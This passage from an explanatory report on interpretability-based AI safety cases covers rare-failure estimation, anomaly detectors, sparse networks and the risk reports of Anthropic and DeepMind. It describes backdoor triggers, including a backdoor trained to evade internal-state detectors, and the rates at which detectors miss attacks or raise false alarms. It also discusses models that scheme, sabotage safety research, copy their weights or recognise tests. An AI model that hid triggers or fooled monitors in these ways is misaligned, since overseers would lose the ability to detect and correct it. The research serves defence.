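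*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work. The method starts with a summary of the input distribution, including each value's average and how the values vary together. It then calculates how each layer changes the summary, dropping the finer details, until it reaches the output. On networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units, the best estimates were more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100.

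The advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer. This matters for safety because sampling can hardly establish a limit as strict as one wrongful payment in a billion. However, the theorem behind the method is about its average error over networks with random weights, so it gives no guarantee for a particular trained network, whose weights are not random.

Even tiny trained networks are hard to analyze. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small networks that do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 weights, ARC's researchers calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They more or less understand a network with 32 weights but not one with 432, and say it would be a major breakthrough to estimate the larger one's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.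 ARC conjectures that the right method can always match sampling's efficiency, which *Low probability estimation* calls the matching sampling principle. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described this goal as surprisingly hard to reach. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the wider plan of using such explanations to detect misalignment an ambitious bet.

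The main drawback of replacing proof with an estimate is that the estimate can be wrong without any warning. Suppose a phrase in the note makes all 100 contributions positive at once. If researchers don't know about this, they will still put the chance of paying the stranger at less than one in three million, when the real chance depends on how often somebody writes the phrase. An attempt at a proof would have failed to guarantee a refusal, which would at least have shown the assessor that something was left to explain.

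*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that relying on average-case analysis is dangerous for advanced AI, because a system with bad aims would seek out the situations that averages ignore. This is a good objection to relying on tests, but it applies less directly to mechanistic estimates, which start from the weights and could in principle reveal a trigger that no test input contains. To do this, the estimation method has to detect the connection between the contributions, and dropping the finer details could remove that connection. Anomaly detection might catch some of the inputs on which the assumption of independence fails.

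An estimate could still support a claim that the chance of harm is below a stated figure, as a statistical certificate can. It would need its own evidence that the estimation method works on trained networks, including ones with planted triggers. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that engineers find it hard to fit probabilistic guarantees into systems they otherwise verify by traditional methods.

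### No formula for a hidden objective

Both a proof about a network and a solver's search of a high-level model need an exactly defined property. Gross and colleagues say their theorem can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. The specification for "outputs the maximum" is one line: f is 1 if the output equals the largest of the four numbers and 0 otherwise. Verification programs in general need a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and try to prove that every input in the set leads to an acceptable output.

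Nobody has written such a specification for "has no hidden objective". Whether a network has a hidden objective depends partly on why it behaves as it does, so the rule f would have to examine the network's internal values and decide which amount to an objective. Smith and colleagues' difficulties with labelling deception suggest that researchers aren't close to having such a rule. Researchers could train a classifier to recognise deception and use its output as the score, but the theorem would then be about the classifier's output, including its mistakes.

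A more practical option is to specify the harm instead of the objective. For the payment network, the specification could require a refusal for every invoice from a payee who is not on an approved list. If researchers proved that the network meets this specification with the residual at its worst, no phrase in the note could get an unapproved payee paid, whatever the network's objective. The network could still favour one approved supplier over another, and ruling that out would require another specification.

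This kind of proof works best when people can define the harm exactly. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues give board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as examples where researchers can specify the inputs and the score. For an AI adviser that answers questions in ordinary language, researchers would need an exact definition of a misleading answer that accounts for what the user already believes.

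## Removing, shrinking or watching the unexplained part

When nobody can prove a useful limit on what the unexplained part of a network does, developers can still make the system depend on it less. They can leave that part out of the running system, train the network to have less of it, or keep the network unchanged and raise an alarm when the unexplained part seems to be affecting an output.

### Running the explanation in place of the network

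Suppose the company switches off its payment network and uses the rule instead, which approves a payment if the payee is known and the amount is within the limit. A trigger phrase in the note now does nothing, because no running program reads the note. The new system has no residual, so the fourth premise is true of it. The first premise no longer matters, because the assessor has to judge only the rule, even if the rule described the network poorly.

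The company loses whatever useful work the network did with the rest of the invoice, such as rejecting impossible dates. If the company could do without that work, it probably wouldn't have trained a network. For a language model, the loss would be far greater unless the explanation were nearly complete.

In 2025, some safety researchers suggested that anyone who understood 99.9 percent of a model could simulate only what they understood, leaving out the 0.1 percent where a deceptive mechanism might be. Ideally the result would still be good enough to automate research, or at least to serve as a trusted overseer while people worked on the rest. Others agreed in principle but replied that existing explanations account for about 20 to 50 percent, and only of the tiny parts of models they cover.

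Another reply was that running only the explained part might not exclude the unexplained part, because a feature's exact strength can carry information that its label doesn't mention. Suppose a feature labelled "payee known" has a strength of 1.00 on ordinary invoices and 1.03 when the note contains the trigger phrase. A later layer could respond to the difference, while a reader would see only that the payee was known. Rounding every feature to on or off would prevent this, but would also damage features whose strength carries useful information, such as how deeply a list is nested.

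Replacement models give some idea of how much performance would be lost by removing the unexplained part. Anthropic's largest one for its 18-layer network matched the original on only about half of the harder test prompts. It also still used the original's attention layers, so running it in place of the original would not have removed everything unexplained. The local versions that match a network exactly can't replace it, because computing their error nodes requires running the original on the same prompt.

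An explanation can also do well on the inputs used to find it and badly elsewhere. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes a test on small transformers trained on simple stories. Given "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the model should continue with "him". The researcher cut the model down to the few parts needed for this task, using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. The original model was right on 89 percent of these prompts and 81 percent of prompts in which both people had the same gender.

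Of 100 attempts to prune the network, 77 reached the target performance. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the two people in the prompt had the same gender. These circuits followed the rule "choose the opposite of the second person's gender", which works only on the prompts used for pruning. Running such a circuit in place of the full network would replace a model that usually works with one that reliably fails on same-gender prompts. A person who simulated the circuit on one of those prompts could see the mistake.

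Researchers have obtained complete programs mostly from small networks. Barez and colleagues trace this work to the early 1990s, when researchers turned recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, into finite state automata. An automaton has a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them, so it can run without the network and a person can inspect every rule. Friedman, Wettig and Chen later trained transformers to learn circuits that resemble programs in a small language called RASP.

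A tool called Tracr works in the opposite direction and compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, point out that the resulting network is interpretable because of the compiler, not because of anything it learned. Such a network is a good test case for interpretability tools, but it can only do what somebody already knew how to program.

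### Training a network to fit a description

Researchers can also choose the high-level model first and train the network to match it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a way to do this called interchange intervention training. For the payment network, it would work as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers assign a group of units to each variable in the rule.
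2. They take a base invoice and a source invoice, swap one variable in the rule, and note the decision it predicts.
3. They make the matching swap in the network and compare its output with that prediction.
4. They adjust the weights to reduce the difference, including the weights that produced the swapped values.

Geiger and colleagues' smallest example is a network with two internal units that reports whether two inputs are both true. Each unit mostly follows one input but also gives the other a weight of 0.05. The network gets all four possible inputs right, yet it fails 6 of the 32 possible interchange interventions. When both inputs are true, the network reaches its threshold only with the small contributions from both of these weights, and an intervention can remove one of them.

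After one training step, the network passes all 32. The leaks still have a weight of 0.05, but training strengthened the main connections and lowered the threshold, so the network can now get the right answer without them. The residual is no smaller than before, but it no longer affects the output.

On larger tasks, the method often improved performance as well. In one, the network saw four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three it should report. With ordinary training, the network was right on 99 percent of the training examples but none of the test examples, which used combinations of digits it hadn't seen. With interchange intervention training, it was right on 94 percent of the test examples, and its interchange intervention accuracy on them rose from 21 to 95 percent.

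In a language task, researchers gave a version of BERT extra training examples built from the high-level model. Its answers became almost perfect, but its interchange intervention accuracy remained very low, so good answers aren't enough to show that a network works the way the high-level model does. Training on the interchange interventions brought both kinds of accuracy close to 100 percent, provided that the researchers placed the high-level model's variable in the middle layers or later.

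The method doesn't always succeed. In a navigation task, networks had to follow commands that required a new direction or a longer route than any in training. Even the best combination of training methods matched the high-level model's route after a swap in no more than 12 percent of these cases. The method also requires a suitable algorithm to be known before training starts, and nobody knows one for most of what a language model does.

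If the training error reaches zero on every pair of inputs, the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers train on a sample of pairs, so the training, like the test it is based on, can miss a trigger phrase that the sample lacks. The training also swaps only the units assigned to a variable, so it does not directly train the other units to do nothing.

### Networks with few connections

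Weight-sparse training doesn't require anyone to know the algorithm in advance. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand remained. Each unit could then read from and write to only a few places, which made the network less likely to spread one concept across many units.

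The researchers tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, or about 86 percent probability on the right answer, with every unit outside it fixed at its average value. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the network did depend on those parts.

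They then worked through three of the circuits by hand, which took about a day each:

| Task | Parts in the description | Connections between those parts and the network |
|---|---|---|
| Close a quotation | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Close a nested list | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description |
| Track a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

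A person could easily simulate the circuit for quotations. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. But 32 of the 41 connections play no role in this account, and an assessor would need to know what they do on other inputs.

The circuit for lists estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close the list wrongly. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar ability. Safety assessors hope for this kind of discovery, because simulating the description exposed a flaw in the full network.

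These sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

One proposal is to use a sparse network to explain an ordinary one. The two are trained together, with "bridges" that translate internal values between them at each layer. In one test, changing the sparse network's record of whether a quotation mark was single or double, and carrying that change across the bridge, made the ordinary network much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The proposed safety use is to build such a pair for a narrow set of safety-relevant inputs, such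 as those involving deception, as evidence for a safety case. The ordinary network would still be the one in use, though, so whatever the bridges failed to translate would remain unexplained.

The circuits themselves may also mislead. The pronoun circuits that failed on same-gender prompts were extracted from weight-sparse networks with a method close to Gao and colleagues'. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* also searched for a circuit that does a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". A circuit of about 30 units did this with over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 units for choosing "he" or "she". Some units also had a different function in the circuit than in the full network. For example, one distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full network.

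These results are evidence against the method of cutting the network down, but not much evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile. The researcher had also set removed units to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. A commenter recommends letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant units to remove, with the aim of making the circuit fail. This is close to pessimal ablation, and it would make it harder for a circuit to succeed through a lucky choice of removals.

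Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ask how many of a network's individual weights have a short description, without choosing a task. They remove one weight, find the words where the network's predictions change most, and have a language model write a small program that predicts when the weight matters. They then test the program on new text. Restoring the weight only where the program predicts it matters should recover at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else should recover no more than a quarter.

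In Gao and colleagues' sparse network, 15 percent of the nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 9.6 percent in a sparse network trained on simple stories, 1.5 percent in its ordinary counterpart and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70M. Sparse training clearly helps, and the weights that are zero need no explanation. But about 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best of these networks still have no reliable description of when they matter, and even such a description doesn't fully explain what a weight does.

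All of this concerns simple abilities. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers another small sparse network as a testbed. The network's neurons mostly follow surface grammar and simple story conventions, and a model of that size can't do abstract reasoning. In a comment on leogao's forum post about the OpenAI work (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo observed that the circuitry for a system's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

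### Whether training can push a mechanism out of view

Training a network to fit a description might make the description less useful for finding a hidden objective. Suppose the payment network's training data include some invoices from strangers that contain the trigger phrase and are labelled "approve". Ordinary training rewards the network for approving them. Interchange intervention training on the other invoices rewards it for keeping "payee known" faithful to the list of payees. The network could do both by connecting the note to the approval through a route that bypasses the "payee known" units. An assessor who later inspected those units would find them more accurate than before, but the trigger would have become harder to detect.

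In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained a language model with a backdoor, using a technique from Bailey and colleagues that penalises any difference between the model's internal values on triggered and clean inputs. The backdoor still worked every time. A common detector, which measures how far internal values lie from their normal range, had an AUROC of only 0.66 on this model, compared with 0.94 on a well-learned ordinary backdoor.

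That penalty targeted detection directly, which interchange intervention training doesn't do, so the result shows that such hiding is possible but not that it is likely. Researchers could reduce the risk by also overwriting the unassigned units with values from other invoices and training the model to keep its output the same. This would train against the bypass only if some of those invoices contained the phrase. They could also keep at least one test out of training, because a measure is weaker evidence once the model has been trained to do well on it.

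Weight-sparse training seems less exposed to this problem. It limits connections throughout the network and doesn't reward matching a particular description, so it doesn't favor moving a mechanism away from certain units. But a trigger may need very few connections, and one that reduces the training error could survive when the smallest weights are removed.

### Watching for unusual reasons

The remaining option is to leave the network alone and check each output as it appears. In 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed asking whether a network produced an output for its normal reason. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when its outputs may not reveal it.)

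ARC's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the trusted examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is still there. If a thief replaces it with a fake, the model may correctly predict the same picture, but that explanation no longer applies. The detector should raise an alarm even though the predicted picture looks normal.

Let f(x) be some measure of the network's output on input x, and let D be a set of trusted inputs. Researchers first explain why f varies around its average E[f] on D. They then ask how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the same explanation accounts for on a new input x*. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are strange in themselves, whereas this method checks whether the network handles an input strangely, which it might do with a dull invoice and not with a bizarre one.

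In the payment network from the previous section, the explained part gives a stranger's invoice a score of −0.5, and the unexplained part normally adds or subtracts about 0.1. If an invoice with the trigger phrase scores +0.5, the unexplained part must have contributed +1, ten times its usual amount. The detector holds the payment even if nobody knew about the phrase beforehand.

The explanation has to go back to the invoice. If the phrase works by switching on "payee known", a detector that checks only the later steps will flag nothing, because approving a known payee for an acceptable amount is normal. The detector has to detect that "payee known" came from the note instead of the payee's details.

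Watching a network as it runs has a large advantage over inspecting it in advance, because the detector can examine the trigger when somebody uses it. ARC expects recognising a triggered input to be radically easier than finding an unused trigger. It also hopes the method would catch a deceptive system as soon as it stopped cooperating, so that its developers could shut it down and retrain it on that case. ARC accepts that this would be too late if the shutdown itself caused a catastrophe, or if people couldn't judge the right answer even after the alarm.

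The proposal depends on a precise idea of what an explanation is, which ARC said in 2022 it didn't yet have. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also argues that an explanation has limited room and may leave out scheming, because scheming makes no difference to the model's performance. The explanation might then fail to distinguish honest cooperation from strategic cooperation. In a later comment, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than in 2025.

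### How well detectors work

Researchers have tested detectors that don't need a full explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained a name from another set, such as Bob. They fitted detectors to easy questions with names from the first set, then tested them on harder questions with new names from both sets.

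The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, even though it could use the unlabelled test questions as well as the trusted ones. On Llama, every method averaged below 0.8 on tasks other than arithmetic, often close to chance. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are higher.

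Keenan and colleagues had much better results with a different approach. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects its confidence in its answers. The model's confidence in a new answer should rise and fall with its confidence in trusted answers if they all rely on the same mechanisms, and should vary more independently if the new answer relies on a backdoor.

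The method's AUROC was at least 0.98 on every language-model backdoor tested, including the disguised one. Another backdoor activated when a user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The distance-based detector scored 0.55 on it, barely better than guessing, while the new method scored 0.98. However, the researchers counted only triggered inputs on which the backdoor worked and clean inputs that got a normal response.

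Keenan and colleagues rated defences on image classifiers by combining the attacks blocked with the accuracy lost, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5. Their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93 when 5 percent of the training images carried the trigger, but a method of this kind reached only 0.63 when 0.1 percent did. Part of the drop may be because so few images produced a weaker backdoor, which left less for any defence to block. The method also needs far more computation than running the model once, and it needs examples whose internal mechanisms people already trust. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computation, then using their method only on the cases it flags.

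An AUROC doesn't show how many attacks a working detector would miss or how many false alarms it would raise, because both depend on the alarm threshold. Some recent work on backdoors gives more direct figures. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the small draft model that many services run to propose a language model's next words, and raises an alarm if the main model rejects unusually many of the proposals. Only 0 to 0.3 percent of triggered requests looked like clean ones, but these backdoors worked almost every time, and a weaker backdoor would go undetected more often. If the draft model had learned the same backdoor, the main model would accept its proposals and the detector could miss the attack.

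False alarms are more common. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector with a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of clean inputs. On models with no backdoor, it flagged between 5.2 and 7.6 percent. At 5 percent, a company that makes 100,000 payments a year would have to investigate 5,000 false alarms, or about 20 every working day. If ten invoices a year carried the trigger and the detector caught all of them, only about one alarm in 500 would be real. Staff who find nothing wrong with hundreds of flagged payments may well start approving them without looking.

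### Why harmless novelty raises alarms

A detector that learns what is normal from examples cannot distinguish dangerous departures from harmless ones. If the company starts paying suppliers in another currency, the network may handle those invoices by an unusual route for a good reason. In the image experiments by Keenan and colleagues, unfamiliar pictures formed their own groups, apart from both clean and backdoored ones. This separation is useful for general anomaly detection, but it also means that anything new may trigger an alarm.

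Changes in how people train a model can also cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that checks a model's weights for a backdoor before anyone uses the model. It falsely flagged two of six clean models, which differed from the reference models only in being trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Because the researchers knew about this difference, they could correct for it by rescaling each model's weight changes to the size typical of clean models before running the detector. Both false alarms then disappeared, and the detector still found every backdoored model in that test.

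Widening the definition of "normal" would reduce false alarms but could make the detector miss the behaviour that matters most. A deceptive system might cooperate during training because this helps it gain power later, and then turn on its developers for the same reason. If the detector accepts "does whatever helps it gain power" as the normal reason, it will also treat the betrayal as normal. ARC hopes to tell the cases apart by what varies. In training, the system's answers vary with its beliefs while its decision to be honest stays fixed, and in a betrayal that decision changes. This may work for a sudden betrayal, but it would be much less useful if the system had already been doing small amounts of harm in the trusted examples.

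### What remains of the fourth premise

Each answer leaves the assessor with a different claim to support:

| Answer | Claim that replaces or narrows the fourth premise |
|---|---|
| Run the explanation alone | Every value in the running system means only what its description says |
| Train the network to be simpler | Nothing in the smaller residual could produce a hidden objective |
| Watch the network | Any harmful effect of the residual raises an alarm in time for someone to stop it |

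Running the explanation in place of the system gives the safety claim that is easiest to check, but this only works for systems simple enough to explain completely. Training for simplicity still relies on the fourth premise, though the premise has less to cover. A small unexplained part can still contain a trigger, so this training helps most when it makes an exhaustive inspection or a worst-case proof possible. Monitoring doesn't require the unexplained part to be safe, but it depends on the detector recognising attacks unlike those in its tests, and on people responding to its alerts.

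A company can sometimes combine these answers with little effort. It could run the payment rule alongside the network and pay only when both approve. The residual could then cause a wrongful refusal, but not a payment that the rule forbids, and the network could still refuse suspicious invoices that the rule would allow. This works because refusing a payment is nearly always safe and a short rule can identify the payments that must not happen. An AI adviser has no comparable rule for identifying misleading answers, and declining to answer may also do harm.

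## What a safety case could claim on this evidence

The payment company can fall back on a short rule, but the developer of an AI adviser needs another argument that the system is safe. In Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Roger Grosse sketched how such an argument might use evidence from inside the network. (ASL-4 was a planned risk level in the company's safety policy.) The arguments companies have since written about real models rely less on internal evidence.

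### A hypothetical case built on features

Grosse imagines developers who can't show that their model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. They also can't rule out that it could sabotage their checks, for example by doing badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. They therefore argue that they would notice if it tried:

1. They learn a dictionary of features for every layer and list concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas.
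2. A weaker model, which triggered none of the sabotage tests, labels the features. The developers also note which features become active when they instruct or steer the main model to misbehave.
3. People examine the suspicious features. Some, such as deception, are of moderate concern, because a single activation may be harmless. Others are of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and should almost never be active in innocent use.
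4. While the system runs, any feature of high concern ends the session. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.
5. They test the detectors on three model organisms. Features of concern are active every time one of these models misbehaves, and switching them off prevents the harm.
6. A red team trains models with hidden flaws, and a blue team uses the whole procedure to try to catch them. The red team knows the procedure but not the particular features, and must explain how each flaw could plausibly have arisen in training.

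The successes in steps 5 and 6 are imaginary, and Grosse deliberately assumed that the experiments would turn out well.

The sketch also includes a way to deal with models that recognise tests. The developers tell the model that it is in unmonitored use and strengthen a feature that seems to track whether it believes a statement. They then repeat the process, this time telling the model that it is being tested. If it is equally capable and equally well behaved both times, they conclude that it doesn't change its behaviour according to whether it believes it is being tested. Grosse warns that steering the model this way may produce internal values so unusual that it behaves abnormally or notices that something is wrong.

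This argument doesn't assume that the features describe the network's computation correctly, which Grosse thinks would be hard to show. It therefore doesn't need the first premise of the argument from simulation, or any simulation at all. The developers need a working detector and a version of the fourth premise, that harmful reasoning doesn't bypass the detector. Their evidence for that premise comes from a few model organisms and a contest. Grosse admits that the contest has no obvious end point. If the blue team loses one round, then improves its methods and wins the rest, the improved methods may work only on the kinds of flaw that this red team knows how to make.

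### Features that almost never activate

A detector can't detect a feature that the dictionary lacks. Grosse therefore proposes measuring how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor and how many a dictionary needs to learn a feature. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor and that a dictionary learns a feature from 50 examples. The developers would then have to train the dictionary on at least a quarter of the model's original data. If the dictionary needed 1,000 examples, even all of the data would not be enough. Grosse regards missing features as a hard problem, especially for backdoors planted by data poisoning, and accepts that the results of these measurements might be unfavorable.

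One reader of the sketch asked how developers would find features of high concern. By design, these are almost never active in ordinary use, yet a dictionary learns only features that are active on some of its examples. Developers could learn the features from an earlier version of the model, or from transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model didn't write itself. They could also prompt the model to misbehave, but they would not want it to attempt a catastrophe when asked. Each approach relies on the same features being active when the finished model misbehaves unprompted. Experiments could show that this is likely, but they probably couldn't justify high confidence in it.

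There may also be no single feature that separates harmful plans from harmless ones. Grosse expects that a feature for "intent to carry out a harmful plan" would be active when a model writes about Voldemort. An alarm might work better if it sounded only when this feature is active and features for fictional characters are not. But the more conditions an alarm has, the more a developer needs a description of how the features interact, so the developer would again need something like a faithful high-level model.

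### Arguing that a model can't scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that doesn't depend on the network's internals. The company argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own objectives. It reasons that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people oversee it, and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. Tests on substitute tasks indicated that Gemini didn't have both. If this is right, it doesn't matter what the residual contains, provided that the model did its best in the tests.

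*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the case's clear structure and open-source tests but had trouble establishing what it covered. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. They couldn't tell whether "the AI model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on Gemini's release.

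The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case is enough to counter the claim. Both cases were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument is about deliberate harm. But if a faulty update can get past ordinary checks by accident, a deliberately harmful one could presumably get past them without much stealth.

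An argument from inability also holds only for a limited time. Developers are trying to improve some of the abilities in question, because situational awareness makes a product more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to state what observations would make it invalid. Arguments from a network's internals need not weaken as models become more capable, which is a good reason to be interested in them. They would also need conditions for withdrawal, because a high-level model may stop being faithful to a network after further training.

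### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic first attempted safety cases for models it had already released. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of a model acting on its own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Such actions include tampering with safety research results or copying its own weights to an outside computer.

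*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains why a plan to make three largely independent arguments didn't work. Bowman's team had planned to argue that the model couldn't commit serious sabotage, that it didn't intend to, and that people would stop it in time. The first argument failed because current models could already do considerable harm if no one monitored them. The second almost worked, but the team couldn't rule out rare situations that throw a model off its usual character. The third failed because no leading developer had all the infrastructure that a compelling argument from monitoring would need. The team instead spent about six months listing nine routes to catastrophe and defending a few dozen smaller claims relevant to them. They called the result a "risk report" because "safety case" suggests methods that rest on decades of failure statistics,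 which AI safety doesn't have.

*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR saw unredacted drafts and obtained further unpublished evidence. According to Bowman, METR disagreed on some details but accepted that the risk was very low.

The later reports use evidence from inside the network alongside other kinds of evidence. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 combined interpretability investigations with simulated scenarios, monitoring of trial use and outside testing. Anthropic said it did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals, or that it could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. If the model could deceive that well, the good results would no longer support the claim about its goals.

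Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes the same dependence explicit. The first of its eight main claims about misalignment is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence that the company would notice. Several other claims rely on this one, including the claim that unknown severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, because they treat the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the company claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Misalignment set off by a trigger in the residual would be of this kind.

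Anthropic's grounds are experience with earlier models, the training process, alignment tests and monitoring. They do not include a person's simulation of a faithful high-level model. Behaviour also led the company to change its overall rating. Its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low. The card refers to the August report for the reason, which is that recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

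The August report received less outside scrutiny than the pilot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

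Internal evidence can reveal things that a transcript can't. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools showed that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts without writing anything about it. By November, the audit of Mythos 5.2 included scores for such internal states. According to cheema, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores each state from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the state to a concrete choice. Test recognition scored at least 6 in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

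These scores are closer to a causal claim than a list of active features is, but a judge's opinion that a state influenced a choice is weaker evidence than changing the state and seeing whether the choice changes. There is also no agreed rule for turning such scores into a level of risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low but complains that, once the company has gathered its data, the judgement rests on "vibes".

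### What a clean audit is worth

The earlier figures for a clean audit, 4.5 and 8 percent, assumed that the audit never raises a false alarm. Suppose instead that it raises a false alarm on 5 percent of systems without a hidden objective, and finds 80 percent of hidden objectives. The assessor again starts with a 10 percent chance that the system has a hidden objective. Out of 1,000 such systems, the audit passes 20 of the 100 that have a hidden objective and 855 of the 900 that don't. Of the 875 systems that pass, 20 have a hidden objective, so passing the audit lowers the chance from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent. If the audit finds only 40 percent of hidden objectives, it passes 60 of the 100, and the chance is 60 in 915, or about 6.6 percent.

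In general, with a prior chance p, a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f,

P(hidden objective | clean audit) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The false-alarm rate hardly matters after a clean result. Raising it from 5 to 20 percent increases the chance of a real objective only from 2.3 to 2.7 percent. After an alarm, the same change lowers that chance from 64 to 31 percent. The prior is largely a matter of opinion, but readers can substitute their own. A prior of 1 percent, for example, would fall to about 0.2 percent after a clean result.

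The catch rate is harder to settle, because measuring it requires a realistic sample of hidden objectives, which nobody has. Grosse's imaginary detectors catch three model organisms out of three. A procedure that finds only 37 percent of hidden objectives would catch all three about one time in 20, so a perfect score is compatible with a nearly 7 percent chance that a hidden objective remains after a clean audit. Testing more model organisms would help only if they resembled what training produces by accident. In the audits of planted objectives, success varied greatly with the tool and the way researchers had planted the objective. Retraining a model until it passes makes the problem worse, because the objectives most likely to survive are those the audit tends to miss.

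For the argument from simulation, the residual, meaning whatever the high-level model doesn't capture, also limits the share of hidden objectives an assessor can catch. If half of all hidden objectives lie in the residual, even a perfect assessor can't catch more than 50 percent of them, and after a clean result the chance that the system has a hidden objective is still at least 5.5 percent.

Testing audits on model organisms is far from supporting strict safety claims. To lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10 percent to one in 10,000, an audit would have to miss fewer than one in 1,000 hidden objectives. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,500 independent model organisms with no misses, but AuditBench has 56 models.

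### When several checks miss the same objective

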